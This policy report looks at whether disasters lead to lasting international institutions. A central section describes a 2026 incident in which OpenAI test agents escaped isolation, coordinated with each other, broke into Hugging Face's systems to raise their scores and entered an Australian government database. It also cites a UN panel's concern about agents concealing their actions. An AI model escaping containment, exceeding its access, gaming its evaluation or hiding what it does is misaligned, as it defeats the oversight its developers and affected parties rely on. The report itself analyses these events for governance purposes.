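| ILO convention on industrial accidents, 1993 | Partial: binding, but unevenly observed | Pass, through the ILO | Fail: 19 members, without the United States, China, Germany or Japan | Little | Pass on paper |
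| European convention on industrial accidents, 1992 | Mostly pass | Pass, through a UN regional commission | Pass within Europe | Pass, mainly for planning and exercises | Pass |
| UN cyber norms, 2015 | Fail: voluntary and often broken | Partial: a permanent forum since 2026 | Pass on paper | Partial, through the contact directory | Pass: reaffirmed in 2025 |
| Paris Call, 2018 | Fail | Fail | Fail: no Russia or China | Little | Cannot be judged before 2028 |
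| UN cybercrime convention, 2024 | None in force | Planned, through the UN | Fail so far | None | Cannot be judged before 2034 |

The cyber norms have survived partly because governments can easily break them in secret, and so have no reason to repeal them.

The ILO convention has a similar weakness, because a government can ratify it without carrying it out. Lebanon ratified it in 2005, but officials later left about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate in a warehouse at the port of Beirut for almost six years. The chemical exploded in August 2020 and killed over 200 people.

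## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026 and how governments responded

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. They did far less damage than the NotPetya cyberattack, which did around $10 billion of damage but never led governments to agree to limit the weapons behind it. Yet within ten weeks of the break-in, the UN Security Council had discussed the dangers of advanced AI, and the United States and China had promised to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Some of this would have happened without the incident, and so far none of it binds governments to much.

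### What happened

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an unusually automated cyberattack had moved through its internal systems over a weekend. It had already reported the attack to the police. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI had been testing how well AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human help, could exploit software flaws. The agents escaped the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and took information that helped them score higher.

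METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted 1,206 agents that had communicated with each other although OpenAI meant to isolate them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and over 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Muncaster's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (2026). OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May. Its staff opened a security incident on July 5, but the people handling it did not know the agents were communicating. On August 26 OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" to itself and the world.

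The immediate harm was limited, though Booth notes that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm. The incident surprised outsiders more than insiders. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening at the company for a while. In April, Anthropic, a rival developer, had disclosed that one of its models gained unauthorised access during internal use.

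On September 23, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). OpenAI said that one model had entered non-public parts of the database in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual records. Australia says OpenAI informed it only months later, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Australian incident did less harm than the attack on Hugging Face, but it matters more for international rules because it involved another country's government.

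The incident does not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well, because OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the public heard anything and the damage was small and mostly invisible. Among the earlier cases, it most resembles Three Mile Island, which frightened people without injuring anyone and led to no treaty.

OpenAI did not have to disclose the attack. Laws in California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but Booth reports that they apply only if an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, says the legislature passed a version that would have covered this incident, but the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others. Sweden could detect Chernobyl's fallout, but without OpenAI's disclosure, foreign governments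 would have had no comparable way to detect what happened on the company's computers.

### The official responses in order

| Date in 2026 | Step | Main document |
|---|---|---|
| September 21 | A UN scientific panel assesses the incident | The panel's thematic brief |
| September 23 | The Security Council discusses AI and international security | The UN's meeting record and national statements |
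| September 25 and 26 | The United States and China agree on an incident channel and a dialogue | Separate statements by the White House and China's Foreign Ministry |
| September 29 | AI companies make voluntary commitments to President Trump | The White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | The state's complaint |
| November 25 | The UN announces a committee vote on AI governance | The UN's press release on the Second Committee |

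The first three steps fell within a single week partly because of the diplomatic calendar, so their timing may make governments look more alarmed than they were. World leaders come to New York every September for the UN General Assembly, and the United States and China had been planning Xi Jinping's visit to Washington since 2025. The incident happened to occur two months before both events.

### A panel that already existed

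The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in August 2025. Secretary-General Guterres told the United Nations the next month that the two would connect science with policy and let every country take part. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed.

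The incident cannot explain why the panel or the Global Dialogue exists, because both had started work before anyone outside OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. The panel presented a preliminary report about a week before the first Global Dialogue, which the United Nations had scheduled for July 6 and 7 in Geneva. "We can no longer say we did not know," Guterres said at the launch (UN News, 2026).

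The UN panel made the incident the subject of its first *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, released two months after OpenAI's disclosure. Already having members and a secretariat helped the panel respond quickly, much as having the IAEA in place helped governments respond quickly to Chernobyl. But the IAEA could convene governments to draft treaties, while the UN panel may only give "non-prescriptive" advice on non-military uses of AI.

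In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions that could together lead to a loss of control: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, it can pursue that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. Bengio said all three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal their actions. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents.

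The AI researchers Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected to this emphasis in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the panel presented a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery and sidelined the well-tested remedy of corporate liability. They also question why the panel chose this incident for its first brief and complain that the panel itself is opaque. A security specialist quoted by Muncaster similarly pointed out that people rented the servers, designed the experiment and decided to keep it running.

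The criticism is partly fair, although the panel did acknowledge the security failure. The two diagnoses also call for different responses. If the main cause was one company's carelessness, American courts and regulators could deal with most of the problem, just as India could make its chemical plants safer without a treaty. If ordinary training methods produce such behaviour in any laboratory, other governments have a reason to care how American and Chinese companies train their models. Birkland found that disasters often produce several explanations, and so far neither of these has been ruled out.

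### The Security Council meeting

France, which held the Council's presidency in September, convened ministers on September 23 to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI. The Council had met on AI in each of the previous three years, so a meeting in 2026 was unsurprising. Britain convened the first formal meeting in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea convened another in September 2025, at which Britain's deputy prime minister called for "resilience", according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*.

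The incident probably explains the meeting's topic and guest list. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including a loss of human control. The outside speakers were Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The invitation to Hugging Face is hard to explain without the attack. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were also expected to speak (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*), but Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting lists only the other four speakers.

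Several speakers made similar requests. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, accurate reporting, common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to evaluate advanced models. Altman also told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

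After Chernobyl, governments also agreed on incident reporting first, but by then they had guidelines they could turn into a treaty. The speakers at the Security Council described what a reporting system should do but presented no treaty text. By the standard of Kingdon's model, they did not yet have a ready proposal.

### The American case against global governance

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Trump promised to encourage the technology rather than rein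 it in, but said the country would watch it closely and keep its lead safely and responsibly.

The administration argues first that people benefit from AI only if they use it. Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi in February that "bureaucracies and centralised control" would prevent this, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In the same speech, published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he presented the problems AI creates as opportunities to make bold choices and improve people's lives. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* explains that the administration also wants other countries to adopt American technology and standards, and offers to help them build "sovereign" AI systems on American infrastructure. In this view, a global regulator would slow the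 leading country down and give its rivals a say in how far it could develop AI.

The incident clearly did not change the American position on who should govern AI, since Trump used almost the same words in September as Kratsios had in February, five months before the incident. It may have changed the administration's view of the danger. CSIS notes that in 2025 Kratsios had dismissed existential risk from AI as an "ideological fixation". A year later the administration agreed with China to discuss shared risks and to keep people in command of the technology.

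The American argument is weakest when applied to accidents. Telling another government about a serious failure does not slow anyone's research, and the United States accepted a version of the duty to do so two days after Kratsios spoke. The United States objects more to institutions it does not control than to international promises.

### The Chinese case for rules under the UN

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position. He warned the Council against major powers using their dominance in AI to pursue "digital hegemony" and said AI should be a shared asset for all humanity, not a game for rich countries, The News International reported. China wants public regulation of technology companies and more cooperation on open-source AI. It gives development and security equal weight because it believes poorer countries lose as much from being left out as from accidents.

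China prefers to work through the UN, where every country has a seat, but it has also promoted its own institution. In July 2025, a year before the incident, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and Xi promoted the idea at a summit in South Korea that autumn. The incident gave China a new argument for this proposal but cannot have caused it. The incident also may not have prompted the third version of China's AI safety framework, which the government released on September 14, 2026, since the first two versions had also come out in September, in 2024 and 2025.

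These arguments suit China's interests. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, American export controls limit their access to chips, and a rule against dominance would mostly constrain the United States. The Soviet Union in 1946 and Russia in 1998 also proposed rules for technologies in which they lagged. The Chinese case could still be right, and many countries with no stake in the rivalry agree that they should help write the rules. But an American government that already suspects China's motives is unlikely to accept a regime on those terms.

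Other Council members took positions in between. France urged countries to write rules together under the UN, while Britain wanted governments to make companies more transparent and prepare for accidents. Russia called for intergovernmental talks but wanted each state to decide its own controls.

### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The incident's most promising result came from outside the UN. After Trump and Xi met in Washington, both governments announced on September 26 that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

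US officials had announced the plan for the incident channel before the two leaders met, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, while China calls it the AI Dialogue.

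On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American description of the arrangement with China. The two governments could alert each other directly to serious incidents and would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Neither government promised to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes.

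As of November 17, public statements had left out basic details the channel would need to work: who would staff it, which incidents would require an alert, and what either government should do after receiving one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The analyst Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation could start with sharing limited, nonsensitive technical information, but that distrust may prevent even that. By contrast, the agreement that created the 1963 hotline specified its circuits and equipment.

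It is unclear whether the November talks took place. On November 17, one day before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen began, the governments had not announced a date for them. Bessent had expected Trump's meeting with Xi at the summit to advance the dialogue. The statement the two leaders issued with Vladimir Putin on November 19 dealt with nuclear risks. Even if the presidents had a good conversation about AI, officials would still need a session to decide what counts as an incident.

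American and Chinese officials had discussed AI risks before July. They held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI came up again in trade consultations shortly before the Washington summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The relationship and some of the ideas already existed, but this agreement is specifically about incidents, and it came nine weeks after the first one to worry governments widely. The incident probably affected the channel more than it affected any other international step, because it gave both governments a recent example of what they might need to explain to each other.

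The events of 2026 show that much about the channel remains unsettled. OpenAI's agents attacked an American company and later turned out to have entered an Australian database, so neither event clearly required a call to Beijing. The US government also could not have passed on a warning unless OpenAI had told it first, and no law required OpenAI to do so. If the agents had entered a Chinese ministry's database, a quick explanation might have kept China from treating the intrusion as an American operation. But China would have had to believe the explanation, and states that run their own cyber operations have obvious reasons to be suspicious.

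### Responses inside the United States

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies made to Trump on September 29. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. If the companies meet these deadlines, the accord will be more than a symbolic response, but it involves only the US government and US companies.

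The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and deals with weaknesses the incident exposed, so the incident very likely contributed to it. The administration also faced other pressure. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the government to support international work on tools to control the speed of automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported the call.

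The letter's signatories were mainly concerned with AI systems that help to build their successors, so the attack may not have been the cause, even though the letter appeared only a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) similarly proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Companies may also have commercial reasons to want rules, since a leading developer can afford compliance costs that would hurt a smaller competitor. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". A slowdown that binds everyone also protects each company from being overtaken while it is being careful. The companies' warnings may still be true, but given these motives, they cannot all be counted as effects of the incident.

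California's lawsuit is the government response that the incident most clearly caused. The state sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Tucker and colleagues thought the UN panel had neglected this remedy. A ruling against OpenAI could change how American AI companies run their tests, since most of the leading ones are based in California. But it would not bind a Chinese developer, and Australia is not a party to the case. The dispute over responsibility for the Bhopal disaster also went to national courts, and it led to no international rule.

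### The November vote at the UN

On November 25 the UN announced that the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, had approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Russia wrote the draft (Sputnik, *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative*, 2026). The resolution would confirm the UN as a place for governments to discuss how civilian AI can serve development, and it also addresses support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. According to the Russian broadcaster Vesti, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future without dictates from a few countries and corporations.

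Few of the opponents objected to the UN discussing AI. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks had taken place. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. Mexico voted for the draft but asked the others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part in the next dialogue.

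The incident had little or no influence on this vote. None of these arguments concerned accidents, and the draft was more about access to AI than about its dangers. The vote also shows that the events of July had done little to bring governments together. France, Britain and Australia had all called for international safeguards or had reason to want them, yet all three voted with the United States. The result resembles the 2018 split over where to hold cyber talks. The resolution still needs a vote of the full Assembly and would not be binding even if adopted.

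### Whether the attention has lasted

During the General Assembly's debate in September, 128 of 194 delegations mentioned AI, compared with five four years earlier. More of them spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). The incident may explain only part of the increase, because AI also improved enormously over those four years and hundreds of millions of people began using it. The figures also don't distinguish delegations that asked for cheaper access to AI from those that were worried about OpenAI's agents. A comparison with September 2025 would better show the incident's effect, as would a count of the speeches that mentioned loss of control.

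Officials were still discussing AI two months later, when the Security Council held an open debate on November 24 about resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. Guterres asked for common standards for advanced AI, shared ways to evaluate and verify its risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He had called for the same framework in September, and governments had not yet created it. His main examples had changed to AI on the battlefield, its possible use in nuclear command systems, and the spread of falsehoods.

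Interest in AI generally has therefore lasted, while interest in this accident may be becoming part of that broader interest. This could help negotiators, since a subject that stays on the agenda gives them more time than a single shock would, but it could also hurt negotiations by letting each government talk about the part of AI policy it prefers. Four months is too short to test Downs's account. Governments took 21 months to sign a convention after the Titanic sank, and the public mood in December 2026 is weak evidence of whether anyone will pay for an AI agency in 2028.

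### The first four tests

The White House accord and California's lawsuit are national measures, so the tests do not apply to them. China proposed its organisation before the incident, so it was not a response. Nobody can apply the survival test to the other measures before 2035.

| Arrangement | Obligations | Standing body | Participation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Fail: advice and discussion only | Partial: a secretariat, but no power to draft rules | Partial: open to all, but the United States opposed the panel | Pass for the panel, which assessed the incident within two months |
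| Security Council meeting, September 2026 | Fail: no new duties | Created none | Pass: the United States and China both took part | Discussion only |
| US-China incident channel and dialogue, September 2026 | Partial at best: a promise to alert, with no public threshold | Fail: no announced staff | Pass for the two leading AI powers | None known |
| UN committee resolution, November 2026 | Fail: not binding | Created none | Fail: the United States voted against it | None yet |

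The US-China channel has the best chance of improving its scores, because the two governments that matter most have already accepted it and could agree on a threshold and a list of contacts without having to ratify a treaty. But it leaves out every other country. If another American agent entered an Australian database tomorrow, none of the international arrangements made since July would require anyone to tell Australia.

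## What statistical studies of many disasters and organisations show

The case histories cover only about a dozen shocks, so larger samples are a useful check. The ideal dataset would list every serious technological accident and whether it led to a treaty, but nobody seems to have compiled one. Researchers have instead studied whether disasters change national policy, how international organisations shift their attention, and how long those organisations last.

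### Disasters and national policy in 85 countries

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, tested whether frequent or severe disasters push governments to prepare better for the next one. Their policy data come from the Hyogo Framework for Action, a UN plan that governments adopted in 2005. Countries that reported under the plan scored their own progress on 22 activities, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). The researchers subtracted each country's average score for 2007 to 2011 from its average for 2011 to 2015.

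The disaster data cover 10,976 floods, storms, earthquakes, epidemics and other natural hazard events between 1970 and 2011. Each event killed at least 10 people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help. The study used events before 2007 only to establish what was normal for each country. It divided each country's events, deaths, people affected and economic losses in 2007 to 2011 by that country's long-term averages, so a figure of 2 means twice the country's average. This makes countries as different as Bangladesh and Canada comparable. It also fits the theory that an event draws attention when it is unusual for the people it hits.

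About three-quarters of the 85 countries reported progress, though the average gain was only 0.15 to 0.25 of a point, depending on the policy area. Countries that had suffered more or worse disasters than usual did not improve more than the others. The correlations were very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Lengthening the baseline from 10 years to 20, 30 or 40, or controlling for income, starting score or type of hazard, made little difference.

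Individual countries varied a lot. Chile's economic losses were about five and a half times their usual level, and its score rose by 0.85, the second-largest gain in the sample. Japan's losses were more than three times their usual level, largely because of the 2011 tsunami, but its score did not change. The largest gain, 1.55, was in Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

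Japan's score also shows how much the measure can miss. Japan set up a new nuclear regulator in 2012, but the 22 activities concern natural hazards, so the score barely reflects that reform. Governments also scored themselves, and nobody outside them verified the results. Nohrstedt and colleagues point out that countries gained nothing by inflating their scores, which makes deliberate exaggeration less likely. But even honest scores could mislead, because a flood that exposes bad planning may lead officials to mark themselves down in the same years in which they are fixing the problem.

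The period is also short. A reform that took six years would mostly fall outside it, and the shipping treaties took longer than that. The study covered only national policy, so it leaves out arrangements such as the tsunami warning system that countries around the Indian Ocean built after the 2004 disaster.

It is hard to say whether accidents would lead to technology treaties more or less often than these disasters led to reform. A government can improve its own flood defences without anyone else's consent, so if disasters rarely lead to that, they should lead to treaties even less often. But governments may learn more from the first serious accident with a new technology than from another familiar disaster such as a flood or storm. The study is decent evidence against the claim that harm by itself produces reform, but much weaker evidence about what happens after an accident unlike any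 before it.

### Measuring bursts of attention

Punctuated equilibrium, the theory that policy stays stable for long periods and then changes suddenly, was developed from studies of national politics. In *Stability and change in international policy-making*, Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues tested it on five international organisations. They used keywords to sort 18,523 decisions from 1980 to 2015 by topic, and calculated each topic's yearly share of each organisation's decisions. They then calculated how much each share had changed from the year before. A change of +200 per cent means that a topic's share tripled, and −100 per cent means that the topic disappeared.

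If an organisation adjusted smoothly to events, these changes should roughly follow the bell-shaped normal curve. If it changed in bursts, there should be too many tiny changes and too many huge ones. Kurtosis measures this:

kurtosis = average of (x − m)⁴ ÷ (average of (x − m)²)²

Here x is a yearly change and m is the average change. Raising the difference between them to the fourth power gives very large changes far more weight than small ones. A normal curve has a kurtosis of 3.

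Kurtosis measures how unevenly change is spread over the years, whatever the total amount. Suppose a topic's share rises by 1 per cent in each of nine years, falls by 1 per cent in each of another nine, rises by 10 per cent in one year and falls by 10 per cent in another. The average change is zero. The average squared change is (18 × 1 + 2 × 100) ÷ 20, or 10.9, and the average fourth power is (18 × 1 + 2 × 10,000) ÷ 20, or 1,000.9. Dividing 1,000.9 by 10.9² gives a kurtosis of about 8.4. If the share had instead risen by 3.3 per cent in each of ten years and fallen by 3.3 per cent in each of the other ten, the average squared change would have been almost the same, but the kurtosis would have been 1.

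Lundgren and colleagues put more weight on L-kurtosis, a related statistic, because a single extreme year affects it less. A normal curve has an L-kurtosis of 0.123. The researchers compared the organisations' L-kurtosis with an index of institutional friction, which ranks the organisations by how demanding their voting rules are, how many members they have and how much those members differ.

| Organisation | Friction index | Kurtosis | L-kurtosis |
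|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 4 | 14.1 | 0.228 |
| Organization of American States | 6 | 8.5 | 0.301 |
| African Union | 8 | 13.5 | 0.305 |
| Organisation of Islamic Cooperation | 11 | 29.7 | 0.345 |
| United Nations (General Assembly) | 13 | 99.2 | 0.355 |

All five organisations change in bursts, and L-kurtosis rises with friction at every step. Their L-kurtosis scores are fairly close to the 0.25 to 0.29 found for national lawmaking in Belgium, Denmark and the United States. This partly answers the worry that theories developed for Congress would not apply to relations between states.

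The correlation between friction and L-kurtosis is 0.93, but it is based on only five organisations. A larger follow-up, *Introducing the Intergovernmental Policy Output Dataset (IPOD)*, found a more reliable correlation of 0.73 across 13 organisations and nearly 37,000 hand-sorted decisions.

Changes within single organisations give more mixed support. The UN's L-kurtosis fell from 0.46 before 1991 to 0.22 afterwards, as the theory predicts if the end of the Cold War brought members' views closer together. At the Organization of American States, more members became democracies, which should have reduced friction, yet the agenda became slightly more punctuated after 1994. Lundgren and colleagues attribute this to new quarrels over trade and with the United States. They may be right, but their explanation relies on factors outside their own index.

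### Why bursts do not show that disasters caused them

Kurtosis is calculated only from the sizes of the changes, so these results can't show that shocks drive international policy. In the example above, the kurtosis would be 8.4 whether the jump of 10 per cent followed an earthquake, an election or a new secretary-general's favoured project. It would also be 8.4 if the changes had happened in a different order.

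Lundgren and colleagues chose not to examine what caused each burst. No obvious disaster explains two of the largest shifts they describe: a sharp rise in the African Union's attention to labour after 2005, and the near disappearance of security from the agenda of the Organization of American States.

*The calm before the storm* (Joly and Richter, 2022) gives a better reason for doubt. It measured yearly changes in the aid and trade of 23 rich countries and found average L-kurtosis scores of 0.753 for aid and 0.523 for trade. Trade also changes in bursts, even though governments only partly control it, so the pattern can arise without political alarm. The study also compared humanitarian aid, which governments give in response to emergencies, with aid they plan years ahead. Planned aid changed more in bursts, scoring 0.868 against 0.731 for humanitarian aid. If disasters were the main source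 of bursts, one would expect humanitarian aid to score higher.

A burst of attention may not lead to binding rules either. In the 13 organisations covered by the follow-up study, the non-binding share of decisions rose from about 20 per cent in the 1980s to 48 per cent after 2000. An AI accident today could therefore set off a burst of UN decisions that are mostly recommendations.

### How long international organisations last

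The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, whose work includes *What Kills International Organizations?*, has tracked the survival of intergovernmental organisations since 1815. She counts only those with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. Governments founded 561 such organisations between 1815 and 2005, and 218 of them, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist by 2015.

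The organisations that "ceased to exist" ended in different ways. Members formally dissolved 58 and let 48 fade away, defined in the data as ten years without visible activity. Another 40 merged with or were absorbed by other organisations, and 61 were replaced by a successor with a substantially different membership or mandate. Some of the 101 that were merged, absorbed or replaced would still pass the survival test, which allows for successors. About a fifth of all the organisations clearly ended with nothing to replace them.

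Lasting ten years is a fairly easy test. Of the 561 organisations, 218 ceased to exist, but only 47, or about 8 per cent of the total, did so within ten years of their founding. So once governments had set up a body with a secretariat and a budget, it had a better than 90 per cent chance of lasting a decade. Survival can mean little, though, since the League of Nations lasted more than ten years and still failed to prevent the Second World War.

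Organisations with worldwide membership lasted longest. European regional ones were about seven times as likely to end in any given period, partly because the world wars destroyed so many of them. Technical and scientific bodies also tended to last. Organisations with more members lasted longer too, although this may be because states like to join organisations that work. Major organisations end much less often than minor ones, and *The Death of Major International Organizations* counts only 21 major ones that have ended since 1815.

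Shocks can also destroy institutions. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that they are a leading factor when international organisations end. In the 1940s, 29 per cent of existing organisations ended, and the number of new ones founded rose sharply after the war. A crisis serious enough to make governments want an AI agency might also damage the bodies they would need to run it.

The loss of a member is usually less dangerous. According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which covers withdrawals from 1815 to 2014, one country's exit may not affect how long an organisation lasts, but several exits raise the risk that it will end. The departure of a region's dominant state can even prompt reform. This is mildly encouraging for the World Health Organization after the American withdrawal, though the comparison is imperfect because the WHO is a global body and has lost its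 largest government funder.

An international organisation can survive without doing much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, sorted international economic organisations since 1950 into three groups. About 52 per cent were functioning, 10 per cent were essentially dead, and nearly 38 per cent were "zombies", which still existed but showed little activity. The organisations that stayed active tended to have secretariats that could attract talented staff and act with some independence.

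Gray has since proposed judging an organisation's vitality by comparing its meetings and activities with its past record. That would be a sensible way to follow the UN's AI panel, which is too new to assess well from the survival figures. The survival figures would not include the US-China incident channel, since it has two members and no secretariat.

### A starting estimate

These numbers give a rough estimate of the chance that a disaster will lead to a durable international institution when nothing else is known about it. For an ordinary disaster, the chance is tiny. The data list almost 11,000 natural hazard events in about four decades, while governments founded only 561 organisations, for all purposes, in 190 years. Some disasters, such as Chernobyl, lead to treaties that existing organisations run, but including these hardly changes the estimate.

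A disaster that alarms governments around the world is much more likely than most to have an effect. No dataset gives the rate, but as a judgement, between 10 and 30 per cent of such disasters might lead to a new binding arrangement within ten years. The case histories suggest a higher figure, but they mostly cover disasters that are famous because something followed. If about half of those arrangements work in practice, as with Gray's economic organisations, the chance of a durable result is between 5 and 15 per cent, so one in ten is a reasonable starting estimate. The estimate would be lower if the result only counted when the states that create the risk took part, and for AI those states include two rivals.

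That figure is the chance that a durable institution *follows* a disaster, which is higher than the chance that the disaster causes one. Most countries in the Hyogo data reported progress whether or not they had suffered unusual disasters, and governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency without an accident to prompt them. Some institutions that follow an AI accident would have come anyway, perhaps a few years later.

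## What separates lasting institutions from short-lived attention

If about one in ten alarming disasters leads to a durable institution, those few may have something in common. The table compares sixteen shocks. An "agreed cause" means the governments whose consent a rule needed accepted the same account of what went wrong. "Leading powers" are the states whose conduct created the risk or whose refusal could block a rule.

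| Shock | Severity | Harm across borders | Agreed cause | Standing body | Ready proposal | Leading powers | Speed of response | Five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic, 1912 | About 1,500 dead | Yes, at sea | Yes | No | No | In favour | 21 months to sign, 21 years to take effect | First treaty failed, successors pass |
| First World War | Millions dead | Yes | Disputed | No | Private drafts | Split: US stayed out | 14 months | Mixed, fails on participation |
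| Second World War | Tens of millions dead | Yes | Yes, among the Allies | The discredited League | Yes | In favour, with vetoes | Charter signed before the war ended | Passes, partly on obligations |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | Over 100,000 dead | Yes, in war | Yes | No | Yes | Opposed each other's terms | Plan in 10 months, never adopted | Nothing to score |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Very few dead | Threatened | Yes | No | Yes | In favour | 8 to 10 months | Hotline passes all but standing body |
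| Torrey Canyon, 1967 | 119,000 tonnes of oil | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | In favour, after changes | 2 years on liability, 16 on pollution | Passes |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No injuries | No | Yes | Yes | Outline | Against a treaty | 6 years for guidelines | Fails on obligations |
| Bhopal, 1984 | At least 2,500 dead | No | Liability disputed | Yes | Stalled UN code | Against liability | 8 years | Fails on participation |
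| Chernobyl, 1986 | 30 dead in three months, many later cancers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In favour | 5 months | Passes, with light duties |
| Rhine fire, 1986 | No deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes, regional | Partial | In favour | 5 years | Passes within Europe |
| SARS, 2003 | Over 770 dead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unfinished | In favour | 2 years | Passes, partly on obligations |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Over 2,000 deaths linked to evacuation | Little | Yes | Yes | Not until 2013 | US and Russia against | 4 years | Fails on obligations |
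| Ebola, 2013 | Over 11,000 dead | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | For funds, not duties | 1 to 3 years | Fails on obligations |
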